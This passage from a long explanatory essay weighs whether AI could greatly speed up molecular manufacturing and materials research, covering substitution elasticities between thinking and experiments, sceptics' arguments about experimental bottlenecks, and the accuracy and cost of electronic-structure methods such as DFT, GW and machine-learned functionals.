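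The project formula is this function with an elasticity of 0.5 and weights of 0.6 for thinking and 0.4 for experiments, which is why infinitely fast thought gave a speed-up of 2.5 rather than 2.

MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect assume an elasticity of 1. A note in the Forethought paper combines thinking with physical inputs in a function that has no ceiling, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. If physical inputs stayed fixed, a 600-fold rise in research effort would then take about 9,300 times as much thinking, close to the 10,000 they allow. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.8, no amount of thinking could raise research effort more than 16-fold. Reaching 600-fold would also require experimental capacity to grow nearly 40-fold. Enough robots might make that possible, but the forecast would then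 depend heavily on how quickly people could build them.

Most estimates of the elasticity come from the wider economy and measure how easily machines and buildings replace workers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. They model the economy as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so the scarcest task limits total output. If automation continues as it has in the past, they project that economic growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that the large gains will not come until machines can do nearly all of these limiting tasks.

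Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons not to apply such figures to research by AI. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, but forecasters apply it to changes of many thousandfold. The data also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. Estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, apparently because firms reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1.

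A commenter on Davidson's post found a deeper problem. If an AI company had all its present computers but only one researcher, an ordinary employee thinking ten times slower than normal, the same function with a typical elasticity would imply that billions of superintelligences could speed up its progress only about fourfold. That is absurd, because real companies with ordinary staff already move much faster than that. The function sets the ceiling relative to the starting point, so it means little without knowing whether thinking or experiments are scarcer today. A field with idle instruments and too few good ideas would gain much more from AI than a field where researchers queue for every furnace.

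Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research, where the experiments are trial runs on computers. They measured how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards computing between 2014 and 2024, as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thought can easily replace computing. When they instead counted experiments as the number of runs near the size of the largest models that a company could afford, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

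The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and, lacking better data, assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In September 2026 a larger group that included both of them called the findings inconclusive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Chan and colleagues also want more data. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published a month later, leaves out experimental computing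 and so does not address the question.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's figures describes a materials laboratory. One of Davidson's main reasons for optimism is that better algorithms let a company run more AI experiments on the same computers, but a better theory of steel does not make a furnace heat faster. Other parts of his argument do apply, since metallurgists can also test smaller samples, stop hopeless trials early and choose their experiments more carefully. The elasticity could therefore be lower for materials research than for AI research, but these studies are not enough to estimate it.

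### How hard is the technology?

Even with a reliable elasticity, researchers could not predict when molecular manufacturing would arrive without knowing how long it would take at the usual pace. At ten times that pace, a 20-year project takes two years and a 500-year project takes 50. Almost nobody has tried to estimate how long given technologies would take, so Denain and Ho, in Epoch AI's essay on AI futurism, want researchers to do this one technology at a time.

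Each estimate needs a concrete target, such as an interstellar probe that reaches another star, makes more probes out of material it finds there and sends them on at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. The assumptions about AI should be equally definite, for instance that each AI can do any job a remote worker can and needs one H100, a widely used AI chip, to run. Researchers would then vary these assumptions and see how the estimated time changes.

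Engineers have long designed machines that nobody could yet build, and Drexler's work on molecular manufacturing belongs to this tradition. Denain and Ho cite the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. They admit that they picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky showed only that space travel was possible, and he could not have used his equation to predict that it would take 41 years. Estimating how long AIs would take is harder than showing that a design is possible, because it requires guessing how many attempts will fail.

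It is hard to predict what a superintelligence would think of, so Denain and Ho suggest starting with something easier to imagine, a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they could not, smarter AIs might still find a faster way, but the exercise would show which extra abilities the forecast depends on.

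Whether Cotra's forecast holds would depend largely on how many rounds of building and testing must be done one after another. If molecular manufacturing needed 50 week-long rounds, the experiments would take about a year, which fits her timetable. If it needed 500, they would take nearly ten years, even if the AIs did all their thinking instantly.

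## The view that experiments set the pace

Many people who doubt a timetable like Cotra's expect building and testing to take many slow rounds. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an early version of this argument in *Thinkism* (2008). He imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on the web in 2045, and said "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario in which such an AI works out in a few hours how proteins fold, emails orders to some laboratories, and two days later has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. "Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems like this.

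Sceptics since Kelly have argued that nobody has measured some of the facts a designer would need, that published papers leave out practical details, that complex devices need many rounds of repair, and that a long plan fails if any untested step fails. People often treat these four arguments as one, but they need separate replies, because a better theory would help with some of the problems and a better laboratory with others.

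### Facts that nobody has measured

Kelly argues that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is probably too strong, since they might find something in old data, but the logic is sound. If two theories fit every existing observation equally well, thinking about those observations cannot show which theory is right. A sceptic in a forum debate about nanotechnology made the same point about Sherlock Holmes. A superintelligence might list every explanation that fits a few weak clues and still not know which one is true.

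The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) applies this to self-replicating molecular machines. Their designer would have to know how parts that nobody has made interact with each other and their surroundings. The author doubts that an AI could learn this secretly through experiments on something else, because most of the necessary knowledge would be specific to such machines.

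Ordinary materials raise the same problem. A commenter on the post quotes Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, which points out that nobody calculates the tensile strength of a particular grade of medium-carbon steel. Engineers look it up in a table, or clamp a sample in a machine and pull it until it breaks.

The argument has a gap, because an unmeasured fact may still follow from measured ones. In his reply to the nanobot post, Yudkowsky said people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding. He had himself considered it the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen to be predictable. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general, a feat Kelly's essay had treated as part of a fantasy.

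AlphaFold is a serious problem for people who make confident claims about what nobody can infer. But it learned from a large database of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no such database exists for the parts of molecular machines. Another commenter pointed out that AlphaFold still makes many errors, particularly in long, loose loops of protein. Designing proteins that assemble themselves into a factory is also much harder than predicting a protein's shape.

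In a 2012 online debate about superintelligence, one participant suggested that an AI with the nuclear physics of 1950 could perhaps have designed a hydrogen bomb without further experiments. History gives some support to both sides. The first full-scale American device worked in 1952. Two years later the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. A better thinker might have doubted that assumption, but would probably have wanted someone to measure the reaction before relying on it.

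That suggests the best reply to this argument, which is that an AI with a laboratory can measure whatever it finds it doesn't know, so it may need only one experiment to find a missing fact. A reader of Kelly's essay went further and argued that when scientists have a good enough model of something, experimenting on the model amounts to thinking. This helps only where the model is already reliable, and titotal has argued that exact calculation is hopeless for all but very small systems.

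### What the papers leave out

A superintelligence that had read every paper about a material might still be unable to make it. A published recipe might give the furnace temperature and heating time, but not who supplied the powder or how damp the room was. Papers on nanoscale work also come from many laboratories with different equipment and technicians. The sceptic who mentioned Sherlock Holmes thought that even a superintelligence could not combine these papers into a simulation good enough to replace the research.

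In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about organisations. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, or unwritten. They expect that AI developers will have to learn it through practice in each industry, and perhaps in each firm for complex tasks.

Even the people who make a material sometimes do not know what makes it work. In the 2000s the US government tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and many of the original workers had retired. The new material had faults, and engineers found that modern purification was removing an impurity the material needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity was important, so better records might not have mentioned it.

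More papers would not necessarily fill these gaps. *How AI could slow scientific progress* summarises another essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry that AI will add to a glut of publications and spread poor software practices. They think breakthroughs already lag behind the growth in papers and researchers.

An AI that ran its own laboratory could avoid much of this problem. It could record the humidity and the powder's batch number every time, then compare the samples that worked with those that did not. It could share any trick it found with every other laboratory it ran, whereas people often have to teach each other by demonstration. It could also write to the technicians to ask about missing details. So missing details would slow the start of work in an unfamiliar area, but they are a weak reason to expect slow progress after that.

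### Rounds of failure and repair

A biologist in the 2012 debate worked on controlling kinesin and dynein, the molecular motors that carry cargo along tracks inside living cells. The biologist said that researchers can make small pieces, but putting them together is "an entirely different thing". Researchers make some progress, run into an unexpected obstacle, find a way past it and run into another. Simulations leave out these obstacles because nobody foresaw them. A superintelligence would foresee more, but the biologist thought it very unlikely that it could foresee everything.

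Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, both of which improved through repeated practice. AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any person within a few hours. With self-driving cars, better software let developers test in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and in turn better software. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the testing from one round to the next.

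The most specific forecast on this side comes from a forum commenter, who thought AI was unlikely to speed up nanotechnology's development more than tenfold. The first molecular machines would probably need unusually pure ingredients and break down often, so the commenter expected several generations of design before the technology was useful for much. Human researchers would need to spend something like $1 billion, much of it on serial experiments. Some experiments need the product of an earlier one, and noise makes it hard to predict how the parts will interact. Checking whether an experiment worked is also slow, because vibration easily disturbs instruments that can image anything so small.

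These are good reasons to expect delay, but they don't show that the speed-up would be tenfold. The estimate is also less pessimistic than it sounds. In the earlier example of a ten-year project, a tenfold speed-up required finishing the experiments in a quarter of the time. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests a tenfold speed-up for pure mathematics, where he thinks perhaps 90 per cent of the difficulty is intellectual and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. Applying the same figure to nanotechnology assumes that AI would make the laboratory work much faster too. If people would need 30 years to develop the technology, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to three years, whereas another participant in the discussion understood Yudkowsky to expect a few days.

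Critics of this view reply that better thinkers need fewer rounds of experiments. One commenter on the nanobot post argued that people depend on constant feedback from the world partly because they make so many mistakes in reasoning. QuesTek needed few design rounds for its second steel, which fits this argument, though the company had already learned from its first.

The comparison with cars is also weaker for materials. Developers could not put thousands of bad self-driving cars on public roads to collect data faster, but a laboratory can break as many test pieces as it can make without endangering anyone. Kelly relies heavily on biology, where tests take months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, whereas chemical bonds form in far less than a millionth of a second. The delays that the forum commenter lists come largely from making and examining samples, and better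 equipment might shorten both steps. Someone would first have to develop that equipment, probably through several rounds of testing.

### Long chains of untested steps

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of working, and fails if any step fails. Its probability of success is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. For an even chance of success, each step would have to be about 93 per cent reliable, or 99.3 per cent if the plan had 100 steps.

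One commenter on the nanobot post used this kind of reasoning to argue against the idea that an AI could design molecular machines that work first time. Small errors in each prediction would build up until the whole plan was very unlikely to succeed. The post's author considers the counterexample of an experienced engineer who designs a complicated circuit board that works at the first attempt. This is possible because manufacturers have already studied every chip and made its behaviour extremely predictable. If each of 100 parts works as expected 99.9 per cent of the time, the board has about a 90 per cent chance of working. Nobody has components this predictable for molecular machines.

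But engineers rarely leave a plan as fragile as the calculation assumes. Bridge builders make bridges stronger than they should need to be, and Drexler notes that people built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses. Another commenter on the post suggested that a superintelligence would likewise include several ways of doing the same job, so that most of them could fail without ruining the plan. If each of the ten steps had one independent backup that was also 80 per cent reliable, each step would work 96 per cent of the time and the whole plan 66 per cent of the time. With two such backups for each step, the whole plan would work 92 per cent of the time.

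These improvements depend on the backups failing for different reasons. If all of them rely on the same wrong idea about how a surface behaves, three are no better than one. The original calculation also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, so it may understate the plan's chance of success. In the extreme case where all ten steps depend on a single uncertain fact, that chance is 80 per cent.

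Testing along the way helps even more. Suppose the developer checks each step before going on, and every attempt at a step has an independent 80 per cent chance of working. Each step then takes 1.25 attempts on average, and all ten take 12.5. At a week per attempt, the project would last about three months. A developer who tested nothing until the end would need about nine attempts at the whole sequence on average. This is a strong argument against skipping experiments, but it doesn't show that a developer who runs them will be slow.

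### From "needed" to "decades"

Almost everybody in this dispute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that some experiments are needed. In the 2012 debate, one of the biologist's critics put the chance that an AI could deduce how to build nanorobots at less than 10 per cent, and objected only to the biologist's certainty. Kelly has "no doubt" that a super AI can accelerate science, but he tells his readers that they need not worry in their lifetimes about the Singularity, the moment when AI makes technology advance unimaginably fast. That conclusion does not follow from the need for experiments.

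A forecast of decades also depends on many slow rounds of experiments that nobody can skip, shorten or run in parallel. A programme with many failures could still be short if the failures were quick. If each round lasted a month, it would take 240 rounds in a row to fill 20 years. Neither the sceptics nor Cotra's side has counted the rounds for any particular technology.

Some forecasts of delay depend more on who controls the laboratories than on physics. The nanobot post claims only that people could probably delay self-replicating machines by years if they wanted to and had a little cooperation from the rest of the world. It predicts that an AI would need help from leading human laboratories for at least several more years, though humanoid robots or highly automated factories might change this over several decades. An AI company that gave its system a well-equipped laboratory would remove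 much of this obstacle.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, mainly because people take a long time to adopt a technology. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. A new alloy could face similar delays if thousands of firms had to change how they made things. But a developer could invent the alloy and use it in its own machines much sooner.

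They also think societies will and should limit experiments on people and organisations. Such limits would slow drug testing much more than steel testing, although governments might well restrict experiments on self-replicating machines too. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so they do not try to predict what a superintelligence could do in a laboratory.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that an AI cannot overcome outside limits merely by improving its own design. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" self-improvement or something like it causes a sharp break with the past. The framework is therefore weak evidence about a world that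 already contains superintelligence.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove such limits. They link to Amodei's essay as an example, which is a little unfair, since he spends much of it listing limits. They also criticise people who only point out that clinical trials are slow. They want researchers to ask whether drug testing could be faster, and what prevents simulations from doing more of it.

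## How far calculation can replace measurement

Simulation of materials is limited mainly by the amount of computation it takes. Since 1926, physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter, and an AI can look it up in a textbook. titotal argues that having the equation helps an AI less than people think, because knowing it is very different from being able to solve it for a particular material.

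### One equation and too many electrons

Electrons hold a material's atoms together, so their behaviour largely determines how strong it is, whether it conducts and what colour it is. The Schrödinger equation describes that behaviour in one short line:

*HΨ* = *EΨ*.

*Ψ* is the wavefunction, which gives the probability of every possible arrangement of the electrons. *E* is their total energy, and *H* stands for everything that contributes to it. For electrons moving around fixed nuclei, in units that make the physical constants equal to 1,

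*H* = −½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ∇<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*i*,*A*</sub> *Z*<sub>*A*</sub>/*r*<sub>*iA*</sub> + Σ<sub>pairs</sub> 1/*r*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

The first sum is the electrons' kinetic energy. The second is the attraction between each electron *i* and each nucleus *A*, which has charge *Z*<sub>*A*</sub> and lies at a distance *r*<sub>*iA*</sub>. The last is the repulsion between every pair of electrons. This term makes the calculation hard, because without it a computer could deal with one electron at a time.

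Suppose a computer stores *Ψ* on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction. One electron has 1,000 possible positions, so it needs 1,000 numbers. Two electrons need a million, because the computer must store a number for every combination of positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom in table salt have 28 electrons between them, which need 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each further electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a computer with a million times as much memory could handle only two more.

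Researchers therefore solve an easier problem with DFT, which uses the electron density, meaning how much of the electrons' charge is near each point. Storing the density on the same grid takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) explains the theorems that allow this, which show that the lowest energy depends on the density alone. In practice, a program treats each electron as if it moved independently in a field that represents all the others. One part of that field, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact formula that a computer could use, so researchers have proposed hundreds of approximations.

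Other methods use the wavefunction and treat the repulsion between electrons more fully, but they need much more computation. Chemists often use one of these, the coupled-cluster method CCSD(T), as their standard of accuracy. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026), its computing time grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, so doubling the number of electrons makes the calculation take 128 times as long.

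### titotal's band-gap test

A semiconductor's band gap is a range of energies that none of its electrons can have. It determines the colour of an LED and which part of sunlight a solar cell can absorb. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), and most useful semiconductors have a gap of a few eV or less. titotal asked how long a computer would need to predict the gap of an unfamiliar crystal to within 1 per cent.

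The comparison uses two methods. The local density approximation (LDA), the simplest kind of DFT, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. GW starts from a DFT result and calculates more carefully how the other electrons respond when one is added or removed. Computing time grows roughly as *N*<sup>3</sup> for LDA and *N*<sup>4</sup> for GW, where *N* is the number of electrons. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and the two methods differ only in how they scale, GW takes 100 minutes. For 1,000 electrons, LDA takes about 16 hours and GW about two years.

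The extra time does improve accuracy. LDA band gaps are often wrong by a factor of two or more, while the full GW results that titotal cites were off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that no current method could guarantee an error below 1 per cent in a practical amount of time.

The two-year figure is out of date because several groups have made GW's computing time grow more slowly with system size. *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured growth of about *N*<sup>2.7</sup> for crystals, and its method was already faster than standard GW below 100 atoms. For molecules, *Formal O(N3) scaling GW calculations by block tensor decomposition* (Zhang, Wu and Su, 2025) observed growth of about *N*<sup>2</sup>. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and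 colleagues, 2026) replaced the full set of electron states with random samples, which reduces the growth to about *N* log *N*.

Here is what those rates would mean if every version of GW took 100 minutes for 100 electrons. Their actual times for 100 electrons differ, so the comparison shows only how quickly each version's time grows.

| Electrons | LDA, *N*<sup>3</sup> | GW, *N*<sup>4</sup> | GW, *N*<sup>2.7</sup> | GW, *N* log *N* |
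|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years | 35 days | 25 hours |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years | 48 years | 2 weeks |

Thomas and his co-workers calculated single energy levels of a silicon cluster with 35,144 electrons in minutes on about 1,000 graphics processors. For a system of that size, titotal's formula would give nearly three million years on the 128-core machine. The newer hardware is perhaps a few thousand times as powerful, which would still leave around a thousand years, so most of the gain came from the algorithm. A superintelligence could make this kind of progress by thought alone.

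But speeding up a GW calculation doesn't make GW itself more accurate. Thomas and colleagues report a statistical precision of better than 0.03 eV, which measures how closely their random samples reproduce the full calculation, not how closely that calculation matches experiment. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared band gaps from four versions of GW and two of the best DFT functionals with measured values, using several million processor hours.

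The popular functional HSE06 missed the measured band gap by an average of 0.82 eV across the 94 crystals for which every method gave a result. Another functional, mBJ, missed by 0.58 eV, and the version of GW that needs the most computation missed by 0.30 eV. The average depends heavily on the choice of crystals, since HSE06 missed by only 0.53 eV on the full set of 472. More computation did not always reduce the error. A version of GW that repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing missed by 0.60 eV, while a careful single pass missed by 0.31 eV because some of its errors cancelled.

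Errors also partly cancel in the most computationally demanding version, making it look more accurate than it is. It gives diamond a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. However, the calculation leaves out the vibration of the atoms, which lowers diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error happens to offset most of this omission. The good result for diamond therefore gives little assurance that the method will be accurate for a crystal in which the two errors have different sizes. For lead telluride, the same method gives 0.34 eV, while the measured gap is 0.19 eV.

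titotal's target of 1 per cent is very strict, though, because published measurements do not meet it. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, found 249 materials whose gap researchers had measured more than once. The typical spread between the highest and lowest values was 0.20 eV, or about 9 per cent of a typical gap. Sometimes the calculation is the better guide. One experiment gave barium oxide a gap of 4.8 eV, while Großmann and colleagues calculated 4.07 eV. Two older experiments had found about 4.1 and 4.04 eV, and the newer sample had carbonate on its surface that may have distorted the reading.

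titotal's argument about how much computing the calculations need has weakened a lot, while the argument about their accuracy still holds for current methods. Neither argument shows what a superintelligence could find. titotal replies that nobody can be sure a much better approximation exists, since mathematics may limit how accurate a calculation can be in a given time. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that current methods are near the limit. One reader asked whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work on the problem, which seems unlikely.

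An approximate answer can also save many experiments. titotal describes researchers who discard 90 per cent of their candidates with a rough calculation, narrow down the rest with a better one, and make only the last few in the laboratory. If this screening rarely discards a good candidate, it cuts the number of experiments at least tenfold.

### Why a tenth of an electronvolt matters

Calculating reaction rates takes more accuracy than this kind of sorting. Atoms usually have to get over an energy barrier to break a bond or move through a crystal. The rate is roughly proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. An error of *δ* in the barrier makes the predicted rate too high or too low by a factor of exp(*δ*/*kT*).

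At room temperature *kT* is about 0.026 eV, so an error of 0.1 eV changes the calculated rate about 48-fold. A process calculated to take a week could take most of a year. Chemists aim for "chemical accuracy", an error of about 0.043 eV (1 kilocalorie per mole), but even that changes a room-temperature rate about fivefold. The effect shrinks as temperature rises, and at 1,000 kelvin an error of 0.1 eV changes the rate only about threefold.

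Computers could in principle find better catalysts for industrial ammonia production, but the choice of exchange-correlation functional can leave the predicted reaction rate uncertain by up to 100-fold, according to Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*. At 700 kelvin, a typical temperature for the process, a difference of 0.28 eV between functionals in a single energy barrier would be enough to change the predicted rate 100-fold.

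The engineer whose company is trying to build molecular machines has had similar trouble. Simulations that took little computing gave very precise predictions, but the reactions did not work as expected in the laboratory. A designer can reduce the risk by choosing reactions with a much lower energy barrier than their rivals. If the wanted reaction's barrier is 0.5 eV lower than its nearest rival's, it should go about 250 million times faster at room temperature, and an error of 0.1 eV in that difference would still leave it at least five million times faster. This works only if the designer has thought of every rival reaction and can find a reaction with such a margin for each step.

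### What machine learning adds

Some machine learning models can make calculations faster, and others can make them more accurate. Machine-learned potentials, which mainly add speed, are trained on quantum calculations and predict the forces between atoms much faster than those calculations do. A program uses the forces to move every atom a tiny distance, predicts the new forces and repeats. This lets researchers watch a simulated crystal melt or an atom move through the crystal.

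The newest potentials cover most of chemistry. *UniFFBench* (2025) describes one family, UMA, trained on half a billion arrangements of atoms. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) reports a comparison of about 10,000 semiconductors that included the general model MatterSim. The model's predictions of how the atoms vibrate differed from DFT results by less than the results of two common DFT functionals differ from each other.

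Researchers usually rank these models on Matbench Discovery, a test of how well they identify stable crystals. *ILMlip* (2026), which introduces a set of unusually fast potentials, gives the leading model's score as 0.935 out of 1. Its own models score from 0.75 for the smallest to 0.91 for the largest. The test's reference answers are calculated with DFT, so even a perfect score would show that a model matches DFT, not that it matches real materials. One of the fast models predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 degrees. The new models failed most clearly on molten alkali chlorides, predicting densities 11 to 18 per cent too low, although these are chemically simple liquids.

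Simulations also have a speed limit that adding more computers does not remove. Each step usually covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because atoms vibrate so quickly. The steps must run in order because each starts from the positions the last one produced. The fastest model in *UniFFBench* took 0.74 seconds a step. At that rate, simulating a billionth of a second would take eight and a half days, and simulating a thousandth of a second would take 23,000 years. Faster chips and smaller models would help greatly, but not enough to simulate ten years of creep in a turbine blade one femtosecond at a time. To predict such slow changes, researchers need a theory that connects them to the fast motions of atoms, and usually some slow measurements to check it.

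AI agents can now do much of the setup for such simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of agents that runs a complex simulation method from start to finish. This saves researchers' time, but each simulation step still takes as long as before.

Learned functionals improve the accuracy of DFT itself. Microsoft's Skala is an exchange-correlation functional learned from a very large set of computationally demanding wavefunction calculations on molecules. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and Vogels, 2025) reports an average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole (0.12 eV) on a standard set of chemical problems, better than the best conventional functionals of a much slower type. Abdallah and colleagues point out that Skala does not yet work for crystals.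 Accurate training data are also harder to produce for solids than for molecules.

Their own functional covers both, and they tested it on an old puzzle. When carbon monoxide sticks to platinum, experiments find it on top of a single platinum atom, but standard functionals predict that it sits in a hollow between several. The new functional predicted the right position even after they removed all data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set. In *Machine-learned Laplacian-level density functional from exact exchange-correlation potentials and energies*, Paul, Kanungo and colleagues (2026) trained a functional on even less data, using nearly exact calculations for five atoms and three molecules. It competed with a respected, more complex functional on tests of chemical energies.

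These results favour Yudkowsky and Soares, because the added accuracy came mainly from better calculations rather than new experiments. They also partly answer the engineer's worry that an AI without a laboratory would have nothing reliable to learn from, since computationally demanding calculations on small groups of atoms can supply some reliable data. The platinum test suggests that a learned functional can make correct predictions about a substance it was not trained on, but somebody still had to measure where carbon monoxide sits to confirm the prediction.

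Researchers can also use old measurements to correct a fast calculation. Carvalho and colleagues trained a model on the difference between calculated and measured band gaps for 752 materials. On materials outside the training set, it cut the average error of a fast functional by 49 per cent, to 0.47 eV. A larger but noisier set of measurements gave worse results in every trial. Better reasoning might recover more from noisy records, but this experiment suggests that the quality of measurements matters more than their number.

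Neural-network wavefunctions are a more direct way to get accurate results. The network takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the value of *Ψ*, so the computer never has to store *Ψ* on an impossibly large grid. The computer samples random arrangements of the electrons, estimates the energy and adjusts the network to lower it. *Introduction to the artificial neural network-based variational Monte Carlo method* (2026) explains why this works without experimental data. No trial wavefunction can have an energy below the true lowest energy, so of two attempts, the one with the lower energy is closer to the true value.

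Larger networks get closer. *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (2025) reports that the error follows

*E* − *E*<sub>0</sub> = *αN*<sub>p</sub><sup>−*β*</sup>,

where *E*<sub>0</sub> is the exact energy, *N*<sub>p</sub> is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and *α* and *β* depend on the substance. The pattern held for 11 systems with reliable experimental values and continued past chemical accuracy. If *β* were 0.5, for example, making the error ten times smaller would take 100 times as many parameters. Li, Poldmaa and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling universal Fermi network toward ground states*, ran a separate correction method on networks of increasing size and found less and less to correct, though they worked with idealised electron systems rather than real materials.

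The computation these networks need often grows as about *N*<sup>4</sup>, which is still steep but much slower than the seventh power for CCSD(T). They also work best for the lowest-energy state. In *Attention-Based Foundation Model for Quantum States* (2025), a network trained on a family of small systems could predict the lowest state of new members but failed on higher-energy states. Band gaps, colours and many reactions involve those higher states as well.

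### Whether mathematics sets a limit

Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives some support to titotal's warning about mathematical limits. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007) proves that a fast and accurate method of calculating the exact functional could be used to quickly solve every problem in a class called QMA. These are the problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check quickly, including all those whose solutions an ordinary computer can check quickly. Almost no computer scientist expects there to be a fast method for all of them, even on a quantum computer. If there isn't one, no superintelligence will find a functional that is fast and accurate for every possible arrangement of electrons.

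Materials scientists need to calculate the functional for far fewer than every possible system of electrons. The proof that this calculation is hard uses specially built systems that encode hard puzzles, and nobody has shown that steel or silicon resembles them. According to *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021), it is an open question whether the calculation stays hard for the densities that electrons around nuclei have in their lowest-energy state.

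Practice also shows that worst-case proofs are a poor guide to ordinary work. Whitfield and colleagues prove that even the usual approximate form of DFT is very hard in the worst case, yet Carvalho and colleagues counted 35,460 publications from 2025 that mention DFT in their title, abstract or keywords. Similarly, the standard simplified versions of the protein folding problem are hard in the worst case, but AlphaFold predicts the structures of most natural proteins well.

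If even a quantum computer could not find a material's lowest-energy state in a reasonable time, a real sample probably could not settle into that state as it cooled. It would get stuck in some other arrangement, as glass does, and an engineer would want to know the properties of that arrangement instead. This makes the worst-case proofs less worrying, but those properties may depend on how the sample cooled.

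Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, used ordinary computers to calculate the electronic energy of a benchmark model of the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Many researchers had thought that only a quantum computer could calculate the cofactor's energy accurately. The estimated error was about 0.05 eV, compared with about 2.7 eV in an earlier calculation.

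They managed this by recognising that the cluster has many competing states, each fairly simple. They started from 78,750 possible arrangements, ranked them with fast calculations and used better methods on the survivors. The main calculations took about 2.8 million processor hours, equivalent to under a minute on a leading supercomputer running at its full theoretical speed. A published estimate is that a future quantum computer would take 8.6 hours. This is strong evidence that insight can replace brute-force computation. However, the benchmark model leaves out many of the electrons and the motion of the surrounding protein, and Zhai and colleagues describe the energy as only a starting point for understanding how the enzyme works.

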